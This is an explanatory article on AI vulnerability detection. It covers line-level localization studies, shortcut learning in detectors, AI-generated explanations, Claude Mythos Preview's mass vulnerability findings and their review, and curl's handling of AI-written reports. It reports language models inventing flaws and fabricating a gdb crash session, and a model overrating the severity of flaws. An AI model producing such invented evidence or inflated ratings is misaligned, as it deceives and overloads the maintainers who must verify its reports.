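In *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) measured how well the lines behind a flag match the lines with the flaw. They used three fairly small models from 2020 to 2022: CodeBERT, CodeT5-Small and LineVul, which is built on CodeBERT and shows developers the lines that receive the most attention. They trained each model on three collections of C and C++ functions. BigVul and Devign are older and popular, while PrimeVul is a newer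 collection whose makers tried to remove duplicates and wrong labels. They tested all the resulting models on the same 18,864 BigVul functions, 1,055 of them labelled vulnerable, because BigVul also marks the flawed lines.

The measurement has four steps:

1. An attribution method gives every token a relevance for the model's output. Pintore and colleagues did this in four ways, with attention weights from the model's first layer, attention weights from its last layer, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients.
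2. The software adds up the relevances of the tokens in each line.
3. It rescales the line totals to run from 0 to 1.
4. It compares them with the flawed lines, which count as 1, and all other lines, which count as 0.

The result is the Detection Alignment (DA) of the function:

$$\text{DA} = \frac{\sum_{l} \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_{l} \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

Here *r*<sub>l</sub> is the relevance of line *l*, and *g*<sub>l</sub> is 1 if the line is flawed and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a function has three lines with relevances 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6, and the flaw is in the second.

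| Line | Relevance | Flawed (1) or not (0) | Smaller of the two | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | | | 0.2 | 2.6 |

The alignment is 0.2 / 2.6, or about 0.08. If the flaw had been in the first line, the alignment would have been 1.0 / 1.8, or 0.56. An alignment of 1 requires full relevance on every flawed line and none anywhere else. A vulnerable function that the model fails to flag scores 0.

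The table lists alignment alongside F1, the usual measure of how well a detector labels functions. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable and recall *R* is the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Training set | Model | F1 | Alignment, lowest to highest of the four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.094–0.124 |
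| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.085–0.121 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.078–0.122 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.101–0.118 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.091–0.128 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.092–0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.0001 or less |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005–0.011 |

(LineVul trained on PrimeVul found almost nothing, so it has no row.)

The two models that label functions best, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93, have alignments of only about 0.08 to 0.12. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most of the correct flags were based on lines without the flaw. They suspect the models rely on shortcuts, patterns that correlate with the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what makes code unsafe.

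The main example is a function called `path_name`. The marked flaw is on line 14, where `strcpy` copies a string of any length into a limited space. The model correctly flagged the function but gave high relevance to five other lines, including one that calls `memcpy`, another copying function. In the training data, 766 of the 10,018 vulnerable functions contained `memcpy` and only 36 contained `strcpy`, so the model may have learned to treat `memcpy` as a warning sign.

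That is plausible, but the counts cover only vulnerable functions. If `memcpy` is just as common in the harmless ones, its presence does not help predict the label, and training would not teach the model to rely on it. The example also comes from CodeBERT trained on Devign, which has an F1 of 0.13, not from either of the two strong models.

### How much a low score proves

Pintore and colleagues did not calculate what alignment chance would give, so it is hard to tell how poor a score of 0.1 is. Suppose a function has 20 lines, two of them flawed, and every line gets a relevance of 0.5. This attribution contains no information about which lines are flawed, and it scores 1/11, or 0.09. Spreading relevance over many lines also lowers the score, even when the ranking is perfect. If a function has 21 lines, and the one flawed line gets 1.0 while the others get 0.3 each, a developer who started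 with the line with the highest relevance would find the flaw at once, but the score would be only 1/7, or 0.14.

Only 5.6% of the test functions are labelled vulnerable, so a program that flagged every function would have an F1 of 0.11. The models in the Devign rows did about that well, which means they had learned almost nothing of use on this test. Yet their alignment was as high as that of the two strong models, or higher. By this measure, whatever raised the strong models' F1 above 0.9 did not bring them any closer to the flawed lines. This comparison supports the conclusion of Pintore and colleagues better than the low alignment values do by themselves.

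Some of the scoring rules also lower the values. Missed flaws count as 0, but a model with an F1 of 0.91 must catch at least 83% of the vulnerable functions, so leaving out the misses would only raise its best alignment from 0.12 to less than 0.15. The models also read only the first 510 tokens of a function, so any flaw after that point could receive no relevance, and 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions were longer. Neither rule explains why the PrimeVul values are so low. CodeBERT's F1 of 0.17 implies that it caught at least 9% of the vulnerable functions, so its alignment on those averaged about 0.001 at most. This is far below what an uninformative attribution would score, which may point to a fault in the measurement.

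The ground truth is a bigger problem, because it consists of the lines that a fix changed. Risse and colleagues checked 100 BigVul functions labelled vulnerable and found a real flaw in only 39, which left no flaw for an attribution to match in the other 61. In 29 of those, the fix had only adapted the function to a repair elsewhere, such as by passing on a new parameter. Another 19 had unrelated edits, such as spacing changes, and 13 came from changes that researchers had wrongly identified as security fixes.

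But the same figures count against the detectors. If only 39% of the labels are right, a detector that flagged only real flaws would have a recall of 0.39 and an F1 of at most 0.56 on BigVul. If flagging the 29 adapted functions also counts as correct, the limit rises to 0.81. A model that scores 0.91 must therefore be reproducing many of the wrong labels. It has presumably learned to recognise functions that appear in security fixes rather than functions that contain flaws.

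Even when the label is right, the line that a fix changed is not the only useful one to flag. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) counted the lines that trigger a flaw separately from the lines that the fix changes. In one of their test programs, an early line reserves space for 50 characters and a later line reads 99 characters from it. The fix enlarges the space, but flagging the line that reads from it would help a developer just as much. Sometimes the decisive code is outside the function. All 151 real flaws that Risse and colleagues found across three datasets depended on such outside context, most often another function or the values that a caller passes in.

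### Earlier comparisons of explanation methods on code

Low alignment could also come from an unfaithful attribution method. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared six such methods on four systems: two that detect malicious Android apps, one that detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker, an early neural network for finding flaws in source code.

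The methods contradicted one another. For the same snippet and the same verdict from VulDeePecker, relevance propagation marked two variables as supporting the verdict, while LIME marked them as opposing it. LEMNA spread relevance over so many tokens that it singled out little. Warnecke and colleagues rated integrated gradients and relevance propagation best overall, on criteria including accuracy, brevity, stability and speed. Pintore and colleagues later used both of these methods, so the low scores in their study do not depend on attention weights alone.

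Cheng and colleagues compared ten explanation methods on seven detectors and included a random choice of tokens as a baseline, which Pintore and colleagues left out. They measured faithfulness by altering the tokens a method ranked highest and recording how far the detector's probability fell. They also measured what share of the tokens in the fixed lines the method picked. The table gives the results for LIME on one detector, SySeVR, with seven tokens per function. The test programs come from a public collection written to contain known flaws, and the real code comes from BigVul.

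| | Test programs | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability, LIME's tokens | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Fall in probability, random tokens | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Share of fixed lines covered, LIME | 21% | 3% |
| Share of fixed lines covered, random | 15% | 3% |
| Best possible coverage | 86% | 28% |

The tokens LIME found strongly affected the detector's output but were hardly more likely than random ones to be in the lines that needed fixing. So at least part of the mismatch comes from the detector, not the explanation. One weakness of this evidence is that altered code can change a model's output simply because it looks unlike anything in the training data. Cheng and colleagues came to distrust this measure. Depending on the detector, between 43% and 90% of the random alterations that reversed a verdict touched neither the trigger nor the fix.

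A detector that flags the right function for the wrong lines can be useless to a developer. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one flaw came from a line that subtracted `cut` instead of `cut + 1`. A detector flagged the right function, but when Cheng and colleagues applied five explanation methods, they got five different answers, none of which included that line.

### Testing for shortcuts directly

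Some tests don't use attribution, so doubts about it don't affect them. Cheng and colleagues took vulnerable test programs that the detectors had caught and repaired them by hand in ways that did not occur in the training data, for example by copying fewer characters instead of reserving more space. The seven detectors still flagged 68% to 90% of the repaired programs as vulnerable. They did far better on programs with the usual repair, so they had apparently learned to recognize that repair rather than what makes a program safe.

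Risse and colleagues went further and trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function. These counts contain none of the code's structure, including the order of operations, which usually determines whether code is safe. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector, and 0.62 on Devign, compared with 0.68. Training and testing took half an hour on a laptop.

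This shows that a detector can score well on the datasets by using shortcuts, but as Risse and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that the published detectors do so. On a third dataset, DiverseVul, word counts scored only 0.11 and the best detector scored 0.48, so that detector was using something other than word frequencies.

### VulnLens: written explanations as input

Language models can explain their verdicts in words, but *Direction for Detection* notes that they sometimes pair a correct verdict with a wrong explanation, or a wrong verdict with a correct one. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual order of verdict and explanation. In their system, VulnLens, a language model first writes the explanations, then a separate detector reads them together with the code and gives a verdict.

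The language model, GPT-5.4, describes each function from seven angles: where its data come from, how it accesses memory, how long its objects exist, its arithmetic, its control flow, the state it shares with other code, and its use of files or networks. The model does not receive the label and is instructed not to call the code safe or unsafe. If something depends on code it was not given, it must list that as missing. The detector combines the seven descriptions with the code one at a time and learns from the labels how much weight to give each description.

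One test function, from the machine emulator QEMU, reads an entry from a table and then advances the position by one. GPT-5.4 classified the function as harmless from the code alone, but its description of the memory access noted that no visible check kept the position within the table. VulnLens flagged the function, and the actual patch had added a limit on the position.

Trad and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 functions from PrimeVul and tested it on 526 others, about half of them vulnerable.

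| What the detector received | Accuracy | F1 | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and explanations | 75.5% | 77.2% | 82.3% |
| Code only, in training and testing | 67.9% | 69.9% | 73.7% |
| Explanations in training but not in testing | 71.3% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| Other functions' explanations in training | 62.0% | 66.8% | 75.6% |

Flagging every function would give an F1 of 67.2% on this test set, so accuracy is the more informative column. The gain of almost eight points over code alone is solid evidence that the explanations help. The last row suggests that it matters whether the explanations match the code, since the same amount of text about the wrong functions made the detector worse.

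The paper acknowledges that VulnLens, despite its better totals, flagged 31.5% of the harmless functions, compared with 28.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model that classified the code directly. Withholding explanations at test time shows how much the trained detector relies on them, but not how much they contribute, because the detector was never trained without them. Labels taken from past fixes may be wrong, and some flaws depend on code outside the function. Accuracy fell to 66.4% when the detector was tested on a second dataset without retraining.

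Trad and colleagues also found that the correctness of explanations had little effect on the detector's performance. Two reviewers judged 97.6% and 99.5% of a sample of GPT-5.4's explanations fully correct, but only 58% and 66% of a smaller model's. Yet replacing one model's explanations with the other's changed F1 by no more than 0.8 points. A detector can evidently perform about as well with partly wrong explanations. Those explanations may still mislead a developer, though the study did not include any developers.

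The test set was also balanced, whereas only about 3% of functions in PrimeVul are vulnerable. If VulnLens had the same error rates at that base rate, roughly one in 14 of its flags would be correct.

The written descriptions still have an advantage over highlighted lines because they make claims about the program that a developer can verify. A developer who reads that no visible check limits the position can look for one in the calling code. The descriptions can therefore help the developer gather evidence for the finding, but they do not explain the model's verdict, because VulnLens does not show which of the seven, if any, determined it.

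### Attribution as an audit of the detector

Attribution on code has been most useful to people checking whether a detector deserved any trust. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes such an audit of VulDeePecker. The auditors first read a random sample of the training snippets and noticed that certain buffer sizes seemed to occur with only one label. A count confirmed that 115 of the 116 buffers with room for 32 characters were in snippets labelled harmless.

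The auditors then ran relevance propagation on the whole training set and listed the ten most relevant tokens in each snippet. These included an opening bracket in 61% of the snippets and a placeholder for a number, often a buffer size, in 71%. Brackets appear in both safe and unsafe code, so a detector that depends on them looks suspect. But common tokens will often reach the top ten because they are common, and the auditors admitted that the explanations were still hard to interpret.

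To test the suspicion another way, the auditors trained a simple linear model on runs of three tokens, so it ignored how distant parts of the code relate to each other. At the same false-positive rate of 2.9%, it caught 96% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 82% for VulDeePecker, and it was 18 times smaller. They also found that VulDeePecker's preprocessing replaced numbers with placeholders and cut each snippet after 50 tokens, which often removed the buffer size needed to tell whether the data fit.

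In an audit like this, attribution only has to suggest what to test next. Errors in single explanations matter less when the auditor looks at thousands of them and can check a suspected flaw with a count, an altered program or a simpler model. If the flaw is confirmed, an engineer can correct the dataset or discard the detector. Pintore and colleagues propose also using alignment during training to push a model towards the relevant lines, but they have not yet tried it.

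A developer checking a single flag cannot average over thousands of cases, and highlighted lines that miss the flaw can make the check take longer than it would with no highlights. Risse and colleagues suggest that a detector should instead produce a proof of concept. Language-model agents that run the code can do this, unlike small classifiers that only read a function.

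## Zero-day findings by Claude Mythos Preview and how they are checked

A language model that can run a program can test whether the possible flaws it finds in the code are real. Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers early access so that they could fix flaws before equally capable models became widely available. Anthropic also ran its own searches of open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. By 2 November 2026, those searches had produced 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities, far more than people had managed to check.

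### What the model hands over

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use the model to search for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and ask the model to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code for possible flaws, runs the program to confirm or reject each suspicion, and adds debugging code where that helps. Many copies work at once, each on a different file, so that they don't all find the same flaw. A final copy receives the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to pass on.

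eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) relays a similar account from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with early access. In its tests the model wrote a proof of concept, ran it, read the result and revised its hypothesis when necessary.

A successful run produces a written account of the flaw, a proof of concept, and steps for reproducing the failure. The model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg marked empty entries in a table with a number that could also belong to a real entry in a very unusual video. The program could then mistake an empty entry for a real one and write outside its own memory. Developers can check each step of such an account against the code and use the proof of concept to see whether the failure happens. Function-level detectors like those Pintore and colleagues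 tested provide neither a written account nor a proof of concept.

### What a reproducible crash proves

A developer can check a proof of concept by running the program on it, without looking inside the model. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues discuss are memory errors, which developers can check with AddressSanitizer, a standard tool that stops a program when it accesses memory it should not. If the tool stops the program, the error is real, regardless of the reasoning that led the model to it. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all 112 were real.

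Like the path drawn through Fok's maze, the crash is evidence for the finding but does not explain why the model suspected that code. A maintainer can usually fix the program without that explanation.

A crash still leaves several questions open. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, lists some that only a project's maintainers are well placed to answer:

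- Can an attacker reach the faulty code? A test may feed data straight into a component that, in normal use, only receives data that other code has already checked.
- Does the project count it as a vulnerability? It may be an ordinary bug, or it may matter only to someone who already controls the machine.
- Has someone else already found it?

The severity of these findings is also unsettled. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack and did not consider it critical, even though it can crash the program.

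Some flaws don't cause a crash. The published findings include a login check that an attacker could bypass and a cryptographic library that accepted forged certificates. A proof of concept can show this behavior, but AddressSanitizer won't flag it, so a person has to judge whether the program should have behaved differently.

### A competition that scored proofs and patches

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, based its scoring on this kind of evidence. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the August 2025 final. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source projects with 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written. The systems could submit four things.

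| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's alert is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the items that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers based the points on how much developer time each item would save if correct or waste if wrong. A bundle has the widest range of points because a correct one spares the developer most of the sorting and a wrong one leads them to the wrong code.

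*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, gives the formula for each challenge:

$$\text{score} = m \times (\text{proofs} + \text{patches} + \text{verdicts} + \text{bundles})$$

The multiplier *m* falls as the share of correct submissions, *r*, falls. At 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing, at 50% it lost 6%, and at 40% it lost 13%, figures that fit *m* = 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>. The penalty was mild, but it decided second place. Before penalties the security company Theori was ahead of its rival Trail of Bits. Only 61.8% of Theori's proofs and 31.7% of its patches were correct, so it lost 16.3 points and finished third, 8.7 points behind. (Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to systems that broke down during the contest, so the ranking is a poor guide to how well each one found flaws.)

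Unlike a crash, a patch implies which code is at fault, but it can be superficial and block only the one input in the proof. The organisers therefore tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams, and *PatchIsland* (2026) adds that they checked patches by hand after the contest. They needed people for this even though they had planted most of the flaws and knew where they were, whereas Anthropic has no list of known flaws to check its search results against.

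### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the number of findings at each stage. The table compares its figures for 2 November with those for 22 May. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* and, for the two reporting routes, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
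|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reported in total | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited 5,087 reports and 629 patches on 30 November, so there seems to be no newer count.

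A candidate is any distinct crash or hypothesis that a model produced, before anyone has checked whether it is real. A finding can then take one of two routes. In the first, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. In the second, Anthropic sends the finding to the maintainer without that check. By November, 63% of all reports had gone out by the second route, and according to the dashboard, these may contain false positives.

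"Confirmed" means only that a firm judged the bug to be real. The 6,009 include bugs that someone else had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because the code is rarely reachable or the attack is outside what the project tries to defend against. Anthropic counts these because it learns what a maintainer thinks only after sending the report. It acknowledges that the firms can be wrong, and considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure.

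Of the later stages, "acknowledged" means the maintainer has replied to the report, though not necessarily agreed with it. "Patched" means the project released a fix after the report, but many users may not have installed it. One in eight reported findings had been patched.

### Why human review is the limiting step

A company can run another search for little more than the price of the computing time. Carlini and colleagues made a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system for under $20,000, which yielded a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. A skilled person must then reproduce each finding, rate it, look for an existing fix and write it up.

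Between May and November, the firms reviewed 4,476 candidates, or about 27 a day, while the models added 14,947. The share of candidates that a firm had reviewed rose from 8% to 17%, but the number without a review also rose, from 21,119 to 31,590. At 27 a day, the firms would need more than three years to review the remaining candidates, even if the models found no more.

Faster review would not be enough, because maintainers also have to keep up. Fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had reached maintainers through the reviewed route. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many were waiting because of a lack of capacity. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that several maintainers had asked the company to slow down and that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Organisations with paid staff working on their own code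 have moved faster. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

### How far reviewers agree on severity

People can't check everything, so they use the model's own severity ratings to help decide what to check first. Carlini and colleagues compared these ratings (critical, high, medium or low) with those of human contractors for 198 reports the contractors had reviewed by April. The two ratings were identical in 89% of cases and within one level of each other in 98%. In the November dashboard's comparison of 1,868 findings, the ratings were identical for 88.0% and within one level for 97.9%.

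Those totals hide a weakness at the top of the scale.

| Model's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm rated higher | Firm rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | – | 132 |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 14 | 35 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 35 | 2 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | 7 | – |

The firms downgraded almost half of the findings that the model had called critical, mostly to high. The overall agreement is also easier to reach than it looks, because the firms rated 65% of these findings high. Someone who rated every finding high without reading it would have agreed with them that often.

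The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is for another reason. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and rated 1,094 of those (69%) high or critical. The equivalent share in the November comparison is 96%, probably because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the most serious ones first. A finding that a firm has downgraded to medium is less likely to be included. The May figure is therefore the better guide to how reliable a "high" rating is before anyone has checked it.

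Maintainers disagree with the model more often than the firms do. In September, Garrity compared their ratings on published findings that both had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Help Net Security describes an earlier set of 27 findings with official vulnerability records, in which only one of the model's eight critical ratings held up. That set is small, but two of the downgrades show why the ratings differed. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for managing automated workflows, as critical. Temporal's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The rating of a flaw in MinIO, a storage program, was also lowered because the attack required top-level access and allowed only reading.

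Anthropic attributes the gap in severity ratings to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and the model does not have when it assigns a rating. That is plausible, and it means a better proof of concept would not close the gap. A proof shows what happens when the attack runs, while severity also depends on who could run it and how people use the software. When they disagree, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

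### The ledger of commitments

Anthropic keeps most findings secret at first, because attackers could use the details before a patch exists. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the findings behind the totals. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, calls this reliance on trust "a big problem". Anthropic partly addresses it by publishing a ledger of hashes.

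A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document that produces the same string. A published hash therefore commits its owner to a text without revealing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out how the ledger uses this:

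1. Anthropic writes up a finding in a fixed format and publishes only the hash and a date.
2. After reporting the finding to the maintainer, it adds the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings.
3. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project and the type of flaw, and releases the document itself.
4. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

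If the two match, the text has not changed since the hash appeared. The document contains the description, the steps for reproducing the flaw and the severity ratings at the time, so Anthropic can't quietly lower a rating that turned out too high. If it edits the details, the hash changes, and the old entry stays in the ledger marked as withdrawn. The document includes a hash of the proof of concept instead of the file itself, so Anthropic can publish the report without the working attack. Someone who later obtains the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the original.

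A commitment proves very little until Anthropic reveals the file behind it. Carlini and colleagues point out that the hidden file could be empty. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date, so they can't tell whether it was a false alarm or a real flaw that someone else had reported. The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes, since they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared online. Garrity found that by September the ledger had received only two updates, both in bulk. To prove when Anthropic knew of a flaw, an outsider needs an archived copy of the ledger from that time.

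The ledger also depends on Anthropic disclosing findings on schedule. The disclosure window is currently 90 days, and in June Garrity counted ten findings that had passed it and were still undisclosed. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, acknowledges that some high and critical findings were still overdue. Anthropic gave the maintainers 30 more days before it publishes those reports.

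For findings reported from 1 January 2027, the window shrinks to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic argues that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. Garrity's September count partly supports this, since projects had already patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them. But a shorter window puts more pressure on maintainers. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, observes that the overdue flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

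### The unchecked majority and Anthropic's reply

As of 2 November, outside reviewers had not checked 83% of the candidates. Help Net Security reports that Echo, a software supply-chain company, warned that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, and the confirmation rate may be lower among the rest. The published data do not support applying the 94.2% rate to all 37,966 candidates, which would give about 35,800 real bugs.

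*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, is harsher. It calls the project's record a "staggering failure" because the ledger marks just 217 findings as fixed. The dashboard shows 629. In Garrity's September count, the fixed entries already named the affected projects, which suggests that the ledger marks a finding as fixed only after revealing it. If so, 217 understates the number of repairs, though even 629 is small compared with the number of candidates.

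VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2%, because the ledger lists about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. The duplicates do not contradict the rate, since a bug found twice is still real, but they mean that the number of confirmed findings can overstate the number of separate flaws. Anthropic found that many of its reported findings duplicated one another, and lowered three of its November totals as a result. The withdrawn entries could count against the rate, but an entry may be withdrawn only because Anthropic edited it.

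Anthropic does not dispute that most candidates remain unchecked. It says that human capacity is the constraint, and that this is a problem for software security as a whole. In May it gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were still within the 90-day window, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. The first reason is now weaker because the May reports are well over 90 days old, while the third has become more important.

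In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026), Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Projects can avoid the wait by enrolling in the service, OSS Scanner, which sends them reports straight from the models with no human review. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), Anthropic warns that some of these reports may be wrong.

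This is a change from April, when Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors manually validated every report before it went out and promised that Anthropic would announce any relaxation of that rule in advance. OSS Scanner is consistent with that promise, since Anthropic announced it publicly and maintainers choose to join. The 3,225 direct reports are less clearly consistent with it, because the May update describes such reports as sent at maintainers' request, but the dashboard's wording implies that Anthropic sent some without being asked.

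Skipping the review gets findings to maintainers sooner, which matters if attackers' models can find the same flaws. It also shifts the checking to the maintainers, who know best whether a flaw is reachable and serious. But they are often volunteers and, as at curl, may already have a backlog of AI-written reports.

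## AI-written vulnerability reports as curl and other projects receive them

curl runs in an estimated thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and games consoles, and a small team of maintainers checks every security report about it. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about these reports for years. At first he complained about language models that made flaws up. In *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) he dates a change to around March 2026, when the problem became a flood of reports that were mostly accurate.

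### A debugger session that never took place

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, examines one false report about curl. The report described a flaw in a function that curl does not have. It included a session from gdb, a debugger that lets developers stop a running program and look at its memory. The session appeared to show curl crashing and the contents of the processor's registers at that moment, but a language model had invented all of it, and the crash does not happen.

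Register contents used to suggest that a reporter had run the program, because few people would bother to make them up. A language model can produce them as easily as any other text, so even a detailed crash log is evidence only if a maintainer can reproduce the crash. In this case, searching curl's source code for the function the report names is enough to expose it, and running the supposed attack confirms that nothing crashes.

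Stenberg says these reports are typically confident and excessively polite, and describe interfaces that don't exist and memory errors that could not occur. He describes how exhausting it was to tell people many times a day that their finding was not real. The maintainers had to check the claims themselves, because a fluent explanation can raise confidence without improving decisions, as it did for the payment analysts.

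Maintainers could not simply reject everything written with AI. In the week covered by Stenberg's *Daniel's week* mail of 13 December 2025, curl received six reports. Two were clearly junk, but one described a real problem, and AI tools had helped find all three vulnerabilities that curl was then preparing to publish.

### From invented flaws to accurate reports

Until 1 February 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, says that he shut it down because of junk submissions, which had become "really intense" during 2025 and early 2026. The project also left HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, for GitHub, which hosts its code, but returned in March because GitHub had not handled reports well enough. By then the invented reports had almost stopped, but the total number of reports kept growing even though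 curl no longer paid for them.

The figures below come from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* mail of 11 April 2026, from *High-Quality Chaos*, and from his autumn posts, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Period | Stenberg's figures |
|---|---|
| One week in April 2026 | 7 reports, 1 of them a vulnerability |
| January to April 2026 | Reports arriving at slightly more than twice the 2025 rate |
| Spring 2026 | 15–16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities |
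| Since spring 2026 | Invented reports "practically gone" |
| 2026 up to November | About 43% of reports "just a bug" |
| 2026 up to November | 81 confirmed vulnerabilities |

In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities that whole year. If the share of confirmed reports stayed near 15%, the 81 that curl had confirmed by November would mean it had received more than 500 reports, or about eleven a week.

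Going by the same shares, around 40% of reports were neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Some of these only pointed to unclear documentation. Others may have been duplicates, since several people often run the same tools on the same code. When Stenberg calls the quality high, he seems to mean that the reports usually describe curl's behaviour correctly, which is a lower standard than being right about whether that behaviour is a security problem.

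### Real bugs, wrong about security

A bug is any behaviour the developers did not intend. It is a vulnerability only if an attacker could use it to harm someone. Suppose a program crashes when it sets three rarely used curl options and then switches protocol halfway through a transfer. A proof of concept can reproduce that crash every time, but the bug is not a vulnerability if no real program uses curl this way and an attacker cannot make one do so.

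Stenberg says that in many recent reports, AI models have tried unusual combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happened, and the people running them treat every small discrepancy as a vulnerability. In other cases the failure happens every time, so anyone writing a program that used curl that way would notice it at once.

The label matters because a confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. The maintainers have to write an advisory, and companies that use curl have to respond to it. If the flaw could never have hurt anyone, that work is wasted.

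Deciding whether a report describes a real vulnerability takes hours to days, according to Stenberg, and better reports take longer. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function after one search, but a correct report raises harder questions, such as whether any real program uses curl in the way described and whether an attacker controls the relevant input. Even experts change their minds about these reports. In a mail of 18 April 2026, Stenberg describes how he confirmed a vulnerability one Friday afternoon and then retracted it as just a bug.

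On 5 November, curl received a single automated email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it and many with a suggested patch. The scanner rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg published the maintainers' verdicts.

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
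| Completely wrong | 1 |

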